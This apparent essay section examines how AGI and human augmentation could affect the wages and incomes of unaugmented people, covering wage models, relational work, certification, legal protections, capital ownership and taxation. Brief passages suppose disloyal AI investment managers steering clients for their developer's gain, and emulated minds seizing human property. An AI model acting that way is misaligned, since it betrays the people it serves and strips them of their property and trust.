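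Before AI can do every job, however, augmentation can lower baseline workers' wages, because augmented and baseline workers supply the same scarce labour. Imagine 1,000 surveyors who each earn $40 an hour for work that AI can't yet do. If 250 of them get an augmentation that doubles their output, the supply of surveying rises by a quarter. Clients might buy the extra work only if the price falls by 10%. Baseline surveyors would then earn $36 an hour, and augmented ones $72. Builders who need surveys would benefit, but baseline surveyors would be worse off in both absolute and relative terms.

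AI can lower wages in this period too, though labour's share of income falls first. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between people and AI when their relative cost changes. More AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. An augmented surveyor is a very close substitute for an unaugmented one, so augmentation may lower pay in a particular job even while AI raises wages across the economy.

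Eventually AI learns to survey as well. Restrepo describes two ways this could happen. If compute is plentiful and only a good enough algorithm is missing, firms switch as soon as it arrives, and surveyors' pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces them. If the algorithm already exists but compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can afford the compute. Wages then change gradually, and total wages rise throughout. Either way, augmented surveyors lose their scarcity premium, as does everyone else.

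### Barnett's argument from scarce resources

Barnett, who published his argument with the research group Epoch AI, expects people to earn much less. AGI can do people's work, so building more of it is like adding workers to the economy. If land and energy don't grow as fast, each worker has less to work with and adds less to output.

Suppose output depends on technology, labour, capital and land as follows:

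output = technology × labour⁰·⁶ × capital⁰·³ × land⁰·¹

The exponents are only for illustration. Because they add up to 1, doubling all three inputs doubles output. But if labour, including machine labour, and capital both grow 1,000-fold while land stays fixed, output grows only about 500-fold. Economists call this decreasing returns to scale in labour and capital. Output per worker falls by half, and so does the wage.

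Better technology could offset the downward pressure on wages. Barnett thinks AGI may speed up innovation so much that wages rise for years, but he doesn't expect this to last, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AGI pushes wages down.

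In the past, when pay fell too low to live on, hunger shrank the population and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. If machines can replace the missing workers, pay no longer recovers this way, and the floor on wages becomes the cost of running a machine, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guessed in January 2025 that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

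The shorter forecast doesn't depend on a shortage of land, because Barnett also argues that AGI could multiply much faster than the factories and railways it works with. If labour in the example grows 1,000-fold while capital and land both stay fixed, the wage falls by about 94%, rather than by half. That would be catastrophic for anyone living on wages, but AGI would probably also be good at building factories, so the shortage of capital might not last long.

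Barnett, who makes these predictions about wages, is fairly optimistic about welfare. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect wages to collapse, but think investments and government payments will make most people much richer. They want to automate the economy as soon as possible and are hiring engineers to do it, so they have an interest in the second prediction being true.

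### Where Restrepo and Barnett disagree

Restrepo assumes that output has constant returns in compute and labour alone, so doubling both doubles output even if the amount of land stays the same. Barnett assumes that land or some other fixed resource eventually limits production. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell finds that when machines can substitute perfectly for people, wages fall reliably if returns are decreasing but could settle at a high or a low level if returns are constant. If people and machines remain even slightly complementary, constant returns make wages rise, at least in his simplest models.

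He also finds that wages can fall without a shortage of land. Owners might move their capital from tools that help people work to machines that work alone. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, people are left with less and less equipment, and their wages can fall towards zero even with constant returns.

Trammell regards constant returns as a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. Thompson and colleagues are less comfortable with the assumption and mention rare earth minerals as something compute and labour can't readily replace. These views are compatible, because with the exponents above it takes a 1,000-fold expansion for scarce land to halve the wage. Land scarcity might therefore have little effect during the first few doublings of the economy but a very large effect later.

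Restrepo accepts that his zone without AGI fails if its residents have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would still rise. But all of that gain may go to landowners rather than tenants.

According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation makes land more expensive only if people end up spending less in total on automated goods. Suppose a family spends $2,000 a month on goods that machines could make. If automation cuts that bill to $500, the family has $1,500 more to bid for housing, and so do its neighbours. If families instead buy so many more of the cheaper goods that each spends $2,500, they have less left for housing, and rents could fall. Spending on food and clothing would probably fall, since people can use only so much of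 them, but nobody knows what people would buy in a much richer economy.

### Limits on AI's use of land and energy

Smith takes the danger of scarce resources seriously and gives the example of horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but after cars arrived, the land under their stables and the work of caring for them were worth more in other uses. He thinks AI could do the same to people by bidding up the price of energy until they can't afford fuel or food. When he reposted his essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

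He is less sure that such laws will be necessary. Turning energy into compute requires chip factories, whose cost has tended to double every four years. If factories are the main constraint, AI can't use all the available energy, and people might keep good wages without government help. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he supports limits in the long run but warns that bans now would put many Americans out of work.

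Restrepo's model suggests that a cap on chips would make workers as a group poorer if compute and human skill were the only scarce resources, because more compute would then raise total wages for any given set of algorithms. Limiting how much farmland and electricity AI can use makes more sense, because a shortage of these would hurt workers. Such a limit might still slow the growth of compute, but it wouldn't penalize a data centre that used desert land and built its own power supply.

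### Workers who cost more than they produce

Some people may not get hired even at a very low wage. In Restrepo's model, a person's work always adds to total output, so it is always worth something. But real workers need instructions, and someone has to check their work and fix their mistakes. If this costs more than their work is worth, employing them loses money even if they work for free.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build a model in which this can happen. They separate competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well output keeps up as a firm grows. For a firm staffed entirely by AI, they find that under certain conditions the value of adding a person, relative to the cost of one AI worker, is

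(human productivity ÷ AI productivity in the person's best task) + (human coordination − AI coordination) × ln(1 + firm size)

In a firm of 100 AI workers, a person who is half as productive as the AI and has a coordination score 0.1 lower is worth about 4% of what an AI worker costs. In a firm of 1,000, that person's value is about −19%, so the firm would be better off without them even if they worked for free. The value falls as the firm grows because slow or unclear communication does more damage when more colleagues depend on it.

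People could still work in all-human firms, but those firms would have to compete with AI firms. In one of Imas and colleagues' examples, twelve human specialists all have jobs until AI coordination crosses a threshold. AI-only firms then undercut the human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. This is an illustration, not a forecast. In another of their examples, specialists keep working in a small market alongside AI that is better than them at everything.

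For now, people have an advantage over AI in coordination. Imas and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who say it remains difficult to get large groups of AI agents to divide up tasks and work well together. In their model, while this lasts, good coordinators, such as managers, can earn more than specialists. In the main example, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41 before AI arrives. Once AI is superhuman at tasks but still no better at coordination than the average person, coordinators lose most of their pay but still earn more than specialists, at 0.48 compared with 0.39.

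People can also lose work that they do better than AI, because handing work back and forth takes time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps, where a person has to check the AI's output before using it. Suppose AI reliably does the first and third of three steps, a person does the second in five minutes, and each check takes ten minutes. The job then takes 25 minutes of human time, including two checks. If AI does all three steps, a person checks only the final result, which takes ten minutes for each attempt, and the AI starts again if it fails. Letting AI do everything saves human time on average as long as it gets the middle step right more than 40% of the time, even if the person would never get it wrong.

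Some evidence suggests that firms already behave this way. Demirer and colleagues compared similar steps in different workflows and found that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. This matches the model's prediction, but it doesn't prove that anyone has lost work they were better at.

Textbook comparative advantage assumes that people and machines can divide work at no cost. When that division is expensive, a baseline human can have a comparative advantage in a job that no AI firm will give them. They could still work for themselves or for other people whom AI firms won't hire, but only if they can afford the land, energy and tools they need.

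## Work that buyers want a human to do

Some customers want a person to do a job even when a machine could do it just as well. After AGI, they may be the best hope for unaugmented humans who need a wage, because replacing the person with a machine would make the product worse for these customers. But they might spend very little of their money on human work, and might be just as happy with an augmented person.

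### Relational work

Relational work is work that buyers value partly because a human does it. The economist Alex Imas, who co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, explained the idea in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by contrasting people with horses. Passengers cared about getting somewhere, not about the horse, so cars could replace horses completely. If a café's customers want a human barista, a coffee from a robot is worth less to them even if it tastes the same.

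Many jobs look relational only because machines are still bad at them. A family might hire a human plumber because no robot can work under their sink, but switch to a robot once one can. To tell such jobs from relational ones, you would have to ask buyers what they'd pay for a person if a machine did the work equally well. Imas wants economists to measure this task by task, and says they have hardly any of the data.

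He thinks relational work could keep labour valuable because humans stay scarce while machines make almost everything else plentiful. In Restrepo's wage formula, the price of compute no longer caps the barista's pay, because no amount of compute can replicate the barista. Restrepo is more pessimistic and thinks enough compute could replace even the human touch.

Imas's category of relational jobs includes more than ballerinas and other performers. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. If AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and patients would pay extra for a human to do that part, Imas would still count the job as relational.

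That makes the category much larger, but it doesn't save every job in it. Suppose doctors spend 12 minutes of each hour talking to patients, and AI takes over the work that fills the other 48. Each doctor could then see five times as many patients, so unless people wanted far more appointments or much longer ones, clinics would need only a fifth as many doctors. Comforting a frightened patient also doesn't take ten years of medical training, so more people could do the job, probably for less money.

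Unaugmented people who did this work would need to be good company. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, compares this prospect with "Nosedive", a television drama in which everyone constantly tries to raise a single public rating. Willemyns points out that an economy of human presence need not have one ranking, since different groups can admire different people. Shy or disagreeable people might still find it hard to earn a living this way.

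### Thompson's case for a lasting preference

In *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay in his newsletter Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to go on wanting work by other people, whatever machines can do. He is confident that most people will prefer human sexual partners to robots, so courtship and competition for status will continue. He argues that a gift any robot could make won't impress anyone, so people will pay for things that are unique and imperfect because a human made them. He expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable for the same reason.

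Thompson also argues that audiences form communities around human creators. Thousands of listeners can discuss the same podcast, while a chatbot gives every user a different answer. He also points to the decline of farm work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, compared with about 1% two centuries later, and their descendants found better-paid jobs that nobody had imagined.

The history is weak evidence of a lasting preference for humans, because those descendants moved into work that machines couldn't do. The argument about sex is much better evidence, but people mostly don't pay for love or friendship, so it offers little evidence about wages. One popular podcast host can serve a million listeners, so an audience that insists on human hosts might support very few of them. Thompson, who makes his living from a newsletter and podcasts, admits that his optimism may be self-interested.

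Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might strengthen the preference, since people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. This could be true, but evolution is too slow to affect the wages of anyone alive today.

### What people pay for human work

People say they value human work. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans than by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people judged the same painting or music less favourably when they believed AI had made it. Columbia Business School describes a 2023 study in which participants valued art 62% less when it was labelled as AI-made.

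Imas and colleagues went further by using real money. They offered people an art print, using a method that gives buyers a reason to state the most they would pay. Some participants learned that a person had made the print and others that AI had. The print was either the only copy or one of 500, and each participant saw one of the four versions. When there was a single copy, people would pay much more for the human print than for the AI print. With 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print than when it was unique, but the same amount for the AI print. Imas described this pattern to Patel without giving the prices. His explanation is that a unique human print connects the buyer to the artist, whereas people already regard AI prints as a commodity.

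Another explanation is snobbery. In an earlier paper, Imas and Madarász found that people will pay more for something when the experimenters bar others from having it. But if snobbery were the only cause, the only copy of the AI print should have gained value too. Sellers might still find ways to make AI products feel special. *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* (Kim, Shin and Shin, 2026) found that suggesting a souvenir would be available only briefly reduced the penalty for AI design.

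Other experiments with real payments have found no premium for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT wrote it and let the others believe that Brown did. To read the ending, readers could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend a few minutes typing out text. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the two groups' offers differed by no more than about 1% in money and 2% in work. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they offered no more for it. The stakes were tiny, and everyone had already read half the story, so people might behave differently when choosing a book.

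*Creative destruction* (2026) found that buyers in an experimental market were willing to pay more for games designed by AI than for games designed by people, and that telling them who the designer was made no difference. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) builds on a 2025 paper by Lane, Pickard and Walker, which reports a laboratory experiment and is subtitled "Consumer indifference between human and AI production".

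In blind tests, people may even prefer AI work. Abel and Johnson cite studies in which participants tended to prefer AI pictures when they weren't told the source, and one in which readers rated AI poems higher unless they thought AI had written them.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the premium for human work seems to be largest when there is a single object or a direct connection with its maker. A story or a game is a copy that anyone can have, like one of the 500 prints. *The Mind in the Object* (Kreuzbauer, King and Basu) also found that people value handmade things more when they are symbolic, such as art or jewellery, than when they are merely useful, as stock photos mostly are. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an online image marketplace before and after it began accepting labelled AI images, and Goldberg told Stanford Graduate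 School of Business that these appear to be substitutes for human ones.

If a direct connection is what matters, care and counselling should do better than stories. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which AI wrote replies to people describing their emotional experiences. Participants found the replies more supportive when they believed a human had written them. Monachou, Das and Goulas have run a field experiment on why students applying to college reject AI in favour of human counsellors. We can't tell from either result how much extra people would pay for a human carer month after month, and a carer's wage would depend on that.

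### How much of the economy it could be

Even a strong preference for human work won't support good wages unless people spend a lot of money on that work. Imas points to a hopeful precedent. In the 1820s the economist David Ricardo feared that machines would take the jobs of his time, and they largely did. But food and manufactured goods became cheap, and people spent the savings on services and took jobs providing them. If AI makes everything else cheap, people might similarly spend most of their income on one another's work.

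Trammell, who took part in the same interview, thinks this probably won't happen, because machines will keep making new things to buy. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting what people would buy once machines were plentiful. The economist might expect people to get all the yogurt, yurts and horse-like transport they wanted, then spend the rest on singers. Instead, people bought cars, phones and holidays abroad, and the share of income going to singers stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same with AI, though he says it could go either way.

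A single invention can quickly make people want much more of a machine-made product that they seemed to have enough of, as happened with computing. Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing fell even as the number of transistors grew enormously. People were running out of valuable uses for extra computation faster than it was getting cheaper. Then AI created a new use, and Patel says the H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago.

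Patel adds that money leaks out of the human economy. People pay baristas, but they also buy machine-made goods, and the firms that make those goods buy chips, energy and robots from other automated firms, not coffee from baristas. The money can return to the human economy only when the owners of those firms, or people who receive transfers, spend it on human services.

AI lowers workers' total pay only if people spend too little on human work. Suppose national income is $100 billion, of which workers receive $60 billion, and AI then raises national income to $5 trillion. Owners invest $3 trillion of that in more machines, and people spend the other $2 trillion. If 10% of that spending goes to human work, workers receive $200 billion. Their share of national income has fallen from 60% to 4%, but their total pay has more than tripled. If only 1% goes to human work, they receive $20 billion,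 a third of what they had before.

So a lot depends on whether the owners spend their money or invest it. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Imas replies that if people run out of things they want from machines, investing in more machines will earn less and the rich will spend more. Trammell worries about people who never run out of such wants, such as someone who wants to explore the universe. They have a reason to save more than everyone else, so they may end up with most of the wealth and spend almost none of it on human work.

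AI firms could hire people directly, but Patel and Trammell expect them to run into the coordination problem described in *Organizing Intelligence*, made worse by AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't read. Relational work partly avoids this problem because it often comes after the AI has done its part, as when a doctor explains an AI's diagnosis to a patient. But human workers would then depend almost entirely on what other humans choose to buy from them.

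### Baseline or augmented?

Buyers who prefer humans to machines may not prefer unaugmented humans to augmented ones. The experiments above compare humans to AI, not to augmented humans, so the nearest evidence comes from sport, chess and crafts, where customers already care about how someone achieved a result.

Chess fans want to watch unaided humans. Computers have been far better than people for about two decades, but the 2024 world championship match between two humans had a prize fund of $2.5 million, and far fewer people watch computers play each other. Organizers ban players who secretly consult a computer. The international chess federation also follows the anti-doping code, though drugs help a player much less than a chess engine does.

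Sports fans are less consistent. Some want to see what an ordinary body can do, while others want to see the biggest muscles or the fastest swim. Most sports ban performance-enhancing drugs, and swimming banned full-body polyurethane suits from 2010 after swimmers broke 43 world records at a single championship. But bodybuilding's drug-tested "natural" contests are much less famous than Mr. Olympia, where steroid use is an open secret. In 2025 the Enhanced Games, a company that lets athletes use banned drugs, paid the swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev $1 million for beating the world record time over 50 metres.

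Craft labels usually restrict how goods are made but not whether the worker is augmented. By law, Harris Tweed must come from the Outer Hebrides of Scotland and be woven by hand by islanders in their own homes. These rules would allow an islander with a memory implant to weave it, but they exclude cloth woven on a power loom, even by an unaugmented worker.

Most relational work, unlike chess, doesn't lose its value to buyers when the worker has help. Chess fans pay to see what a person can do unaided, while patients pay for good care from someone who understands what it is like to be ill. A nurse whose implant stops her forgetting things is still human, and many patients would probably prefer her. Art buyers don't seem to insist on unaided work either. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that a Christie's auction of AI art brought in $728,784, including $277,200 for a work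 by the well-known artist Refik Anadol.

Buyers may be put off more by a worker's constant use of AI than by an enhanced memory. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people found a message less supportive when they suspected that AI had helped a human write it. Someone who wants a friend's or counsellor's own thoughts doesn't get them if an AI is suggesting what to say. Unaugmented humans who also refuse AI help might therefore have an advantage in this kind of work.

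Unaugmented workers would also have less to fear from augmented competitors when buyers pay for time. An augmentation might let a surveyor survey twice as much land in a day, but a companion, even if it made them wittier and able to charge more, couldn't serve twice as many people without giving each person less time.

### Proving that work is unaugmented

A baseline worker can charge extra for being unaugmented only if customers believe it, and customers are bad at telling whether it's true. In a pre-test for the experiment by Lane and colleagues, people estimated the chance that a human had made each picture. *Valuing AI Art* reports that their estimates were off by an average of 43.5 percentage points. Answering 50% every time would have been off by 50. *Beauty Is Human* mainly found that when people love an AI picture, they tend to think a human made it, so dishonest sellers could pass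 off AI work as human.

Certification might help. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, lets authors register books as human-written and use a logo that says so. *Dream machine* (2026) expects "certified human" work to become a luxury like organic food, and cites a survey in which 76% of consumers said it was important to know whether content was human-made. The survey result is much weaker evidence than willingness to pay for certification would be.

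Certifying that a person is unaugmented would be harder than certifying a product. A scan can find an implant, but a blood test can detect a drug only for a limited time. Embryo selection doesn't change the chosen embryo's genes, so an inspector would have to rely on clinic records or the parents' word. AI help is even easier to hide, since a writer can read an AI's draft and type something similar.

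Sport can police doping because a few stars earn enough to justify intrusive checks. Top athletes must tell drug testers where to find them for one hour every day. A café worker is unlikely to accept that for a small premium on each cup of coffee, and the café is unlikely to pay for the testing. Certification therefore seems practical mainly for contests, live performances and expensive one-off objects. In a small community, customers who know the worker personally might not need it.

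### Jobs reserved for humans by law

Humans could keep some jobs even if customers would accept a machine. Imas notes that clients pay a lawyer partly to have someone licensed take responsibility for the work. Governments can also ban the use of AI for certain work. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, while still allowing licensed therapists to use AI for tasks such as scheduling.

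Trammell regards such rules, and the expectation that judges, jurors and legislators must be human, as transitional. People have changed how they organize politics many times, and he thinks that if AI-run systems become much more efficient, they will tend to outcompete the others. The argument is plausible over centuries but weaker over one working life, since several rich countries have kept juries for hundreds of years even though they are slow and expensive.

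The law can protect a job for decades without a good technical reason. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949. Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951 and relaxed it only in 2023, when it let stations make up to half their pumps self-service. But an attendant adds little cost. If AI lawyers were both better and a hundred times cheaper than human ones, clients would have a far stronger reason to demand a change in the law, or to ignore the law and use a chatbot.

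Liability probably protects human jobs even less securely than licensing does. A court needs someone to hold responsible, but that could be the company that sells the AI, backed by an insurer. Once AI makes fewer costly mistakes than people do, insurers will have a reason to charge more when a human does the work, which would make liability a reason not to hire people.

Laws that reserve jobs for humans don't reserve them for unaugmented humans either. An augmented lawyer can hold a licence, and might find the exam easier. A government could set aside some jobs for unaugmented people, but it would have to verify who qualified and persuade everyone else to pay for a service that might be worse. Wages from these jobs would be closer to a transfer than to market income, because they would last only as long as the government was willing to protect them.

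## Living from property or transfers instead of wages

Unaugmented people whose work nobody wants to buy could still live well on income from shares or land, or on a pension or other public payments, as many retired people do now. AI might make this easier by raising returns on capital. At a return of 4% a year, an income of $50,000 requires $1.25 million of capital. At 20%, which might be possible in an economy that machines can expand quickly, it requires only $250,000. But many people have far less than that, and those who have it would need the law to keep protecting it.

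### Hanson's retired humans

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which almost every human lives from property or transfers instead of wages. He supposes that the first machines to match people are whole-brain emulations, or ems. Because ems are cheap to copy, competition pushes their wages down to the cost of running them, which is well below what a human needs to survive. Every human therefore has to retire at about the same time. But humans start out owning all the capital, and Hanson thinks the em economy could double every month. At that rate, $1,000 in investments would become about $4 million in a year.

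Anyone without investments would starve unless they had insurance or others shared with them. Hanson expects some societies to arrange insurance or sharing in time and others not to. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says the change might take only five years once it began, so people should prepare before clear signs appear.

The ems would also have to leave human property alone. Hanson hopes they would, because workers today don't kill retired people and take their savings. Workers hold back partly because they like some retirees, and partly because such an attack would threaten institutions that workers need too. Ems would also retire eventually, so they would have a similar reason to hold back if they shared courts, banks and governments with humans and kept social ties to them. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among vastly more capable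 robots to retiring abroad, where your neighbours' values matter less than whether they respect your property.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected on Econlib (2016) that thousands of years would pass for ems in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and 100 generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure that year would be about 40%. At the speed Hanson considers typical for ems, a thousand times human speed, 40 generations of 25 years each would pass in a year, and the chance would be about 18%. In a later exchange on Econlib, Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry.

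Caplan made up the 0.5%, and he expects people to copy only docile workers, who would be little threat. But the speed of ems is a problem whatever the right number is. A woman who retired at 60 and died at 90 would need ems to respect her shares for 30,000 of their years, far longer than any human legal system has lasted. Hanson doesn't claim they would. He expects the em era to last only a year or two of human time, and says he doesn't know what would come after.

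### Why capital would stop raising wages

Any AI that can do all the work raises the question of who owns the machines, whether or not it copies human brains. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) approach this question through economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Piketty reasoned that the rich save more and earn higher returns.

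Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because owners needed workers to make use of their capital. A carpenter, for example, gets little use from a third hammer. As owners accumulated more hammers, they earned less from each one, and carpenters' wages rose because each carpenter had more tools to use.

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to keep returns on capital high as owners accumulate more of it, so capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Suppose owners have $100 billion of capital that earns 10%, or $10 billion a year, and they double it. If there aren't enough workers to use the new machines, the return might fall to 4%, and the owners would earn only $8 billion in total. If the new machines can run themselves, the return might fall only to 8%, and the owners would earn $16 billion.

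They accept that wages might still be very high in absolute terms, but for people who can't earn a wage, what matters is their share of the capital.

### Who would own it

Most people own very little of the capital that would gain from automation. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. Among American households, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%.

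Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Trammell and Patel think cheap houses would gain little value from automation, because they aren't used to make robots or computers and the very rich won't want to live in them. Owning a home still protects a family from rising rents, but the family would need income from elsewhere to buy food.

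Wealth gaps among owners would probably grow too. People who reinvest almost all their returns build wealth faster than people who spend them, and once machines don't need workers, that investment would no longer raise wages. Big investors can also buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New entrepreneurs used to displace old fortunes, but that would stop once AI did their work.

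How much risk investors take also matters. An investment that each year either doubles or loses 60% of its value, with equal chances, gains 20% a year on average. But one good year and one bad year turn a dollar into 80 cents, so someone who puts everything into it typically loses about 11% a year. Someone who starts each year with a third of their wealth in it and the rest in cash typically gains about 3%. The one-third share comes from the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way will eventually own almost everything.

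### When a shrinking share is harmless

Someone can fall far behind the richest investors and still live well. Suppose a retired man has $500,000 that earns 20% a year. He spends $90,000 in the first year and the same fraction of his wealth every year after that, so his wealth grows by 2% a year. Total wealth and the economy both grow by 20% a year. After 50 years, his wealth is 2.7 times as large, at about $1.35 million, and he spends $242,000 a year. But the economy is about 9,100 times as large, so his share of total wealth has fallen to about 0.03% of its starting value. To keep the same share, he would have had to spend nothing for 50 years.

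If an unaugmented person mainly wants things machines can make, such as food, medicine and entertainment, his smaller share does him no harm. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone's material desires were met. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says he would happily take a thousand times his current wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

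Rent could still ruin him. If the land under his home rents for $10,000 a year at first and the rent grows by 20% a year, as the economy does, it takes his whole budget after 14 years. Electricity could also become unaffordable if supply grew slowly and data centres outbid households.

Trammell and Patel think a shortage of natural resources is probably a long way off. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre. But if the price of that acre rose as fast as an economy growing by 20% a year, it would be about $8.4 million after 50 years. Barnett's worry about scarce land is therefore serious for renters even while land is a small part of the economy.

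Safety can depend entirely on relative wealth. Suppose the retired man has a neighbour who starts out equally rich and reinvests everything. They go to court over their property boundary, each spends 1% of his wealth on AI lawyers, and each man's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. The retired man's chance would be 1 in 2 at the start, but about 1 in 3,400 after 50 years. Capping legal spending would help him, as would a police force that protected everyone equally. Private armies would make things much worse. Mowshowitz doesn't think inequality is bad in itself, but he thinks people are often right to fear it because wealth turns into power.

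### Whether AI managers would make investors equal

Unaugmented investors wouldn't need to understand markets. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone will earn the same return and the distribution of wealth will stay roughly fixed. If so, augmented investors would have no advantage, because they would also leave the decisions to AI.

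Trammell and Patel expect less equality than this. They think people with equal budgets will get equally good advice, but the rich will have much bigger budgets. If a useful analysis costs $10,000 a year, it takes a fifth of a $50,000 portfolio but only 0.001% of a $1 billion one. Small savers could share the cost by pooling their money in a pension fund. They could also buy an index fund, which holds a little of every listed company and needs almost no analysis, but it would exclude companies that stayed private.

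AI managers would also have to act in their clients' interests. A client who can't follow an AI's reasoning will struggle to tell whether it recommends a fund because the fund is good or because the fund's owner pays the AI's developer. Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel's scenario requires people to stay in control of their investments even though AI thinks far better than they do.

Augmented clients would have nearly the same problem, since they too would be far less capable than the AI. Both groups would benefit from a legal duty on AI managers to act in the client's interest, independent tests of whether they do, and limits on how much money they can move without permission. Someone who refused to use AI at all could keep an index fund. They might earn less than other investors but would be less exposed to a disloyal manager.

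### The case for taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the rich. They admit it would slow growth, because an economy that grows by building more machines depends on saving. They prefer it to taxing only income or spending because it would spread income, ownership of capital, and the power that comes with ownership. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, since people tend to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

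A tax on land wouldn't slow growth or drive investment abroad, but it couldn't raise more than landowners earn. It would also do little to stop other fortunes from growing.

The capital tax would have to be global because robot factories wouldn't need local workers and could go almost anywhere. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries, capital earns 100% a year, and one country raises its tax. If the owner puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the owner's capital within about a year. At today's returns, this would take a decade or more. Trammell later added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but ownership would still eventually become completely concentrated.

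In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) doubts both the prediction and the tax. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital's share of income can approach 100% only if capital keeps growing without limit. The return on capital must then stay high enough to satisfy savers and cover depreciation, however much capital has accumulated. Rapid progress makes this harder by making last year's chips obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, new chips must always earn 33% a year. Once they earn less, capital stops accumulating, perhaps when its share is 70% or 80%.

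Whether workers' share of income falls to 20% or to zero matters a great deal to them, but much less to people who can't earn a wage in either case. The argument about obsolescence may also be weaker than it seems. Old chips lose value largely because new ones do more work for the same money, so savers can buy more computing power with each dollar. Total computing power could therefore keep growing quickly even though each chip soon became worthless.

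Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers won't invest for less than 4% a year after tax. If the government takes half the return, investments have to earn 8% before tax, and nobody builds the machines that would have earned 6%. Owners still get their 4%, but workers have fewer machines to use, so they produce less and their wages fall. Making the tax global doesn't solve this, because people can still spend their money instead of investing it. The more easily capital can grow, the more a tax shrinks it, and Trammell and Patel expect it to grow easily.

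Mowshowitz thinks this is irrelevant because labour is worth nothing in the scenario. He is right about people who live entirely on public payments, since they have no wages to lose and they benefit from any tax that funds those payments. But a heavy capital tax introduced while most people still have jobs could make many workers poorer.

Supporting everyone would take a much smaller tax than keeping wealth equal. Paying $50,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost $17 trillion, more than half of current US national income of about $30 trillion. If the economy grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, the same payments would cost about 0.6% of national income.

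### Payments that governments can stop

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will weaken society's incentives to care about people, so it matters how easily a government could stop paying them. A universal income funded from each year's taxes is the easiest to stop, because legislators can cut it in an ordinary budget or leave the amount unchanged while prices rise. Cuts would anger the voters who receive it, but that protects them only while their votes count.

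A public investment fund is harder to take away, but a government may still be able to cut its payments. Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund. Politicians can't spend the principal, but the yearly dividend to residents isn't protected. The governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, the same as the first one in 1982, though prices had more than tripled.

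Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it pays them no dividend. The government spends part of it through the national budget, under a guideline that limits withdrawals to about 3% of the fund a year on average. The guideline is a political agreement, not a constitutional rule. The fund has lasted through many changes of government, which is encouraging, but Norway is a democracy that still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and neither fund is evidence of what a government would do without that need.

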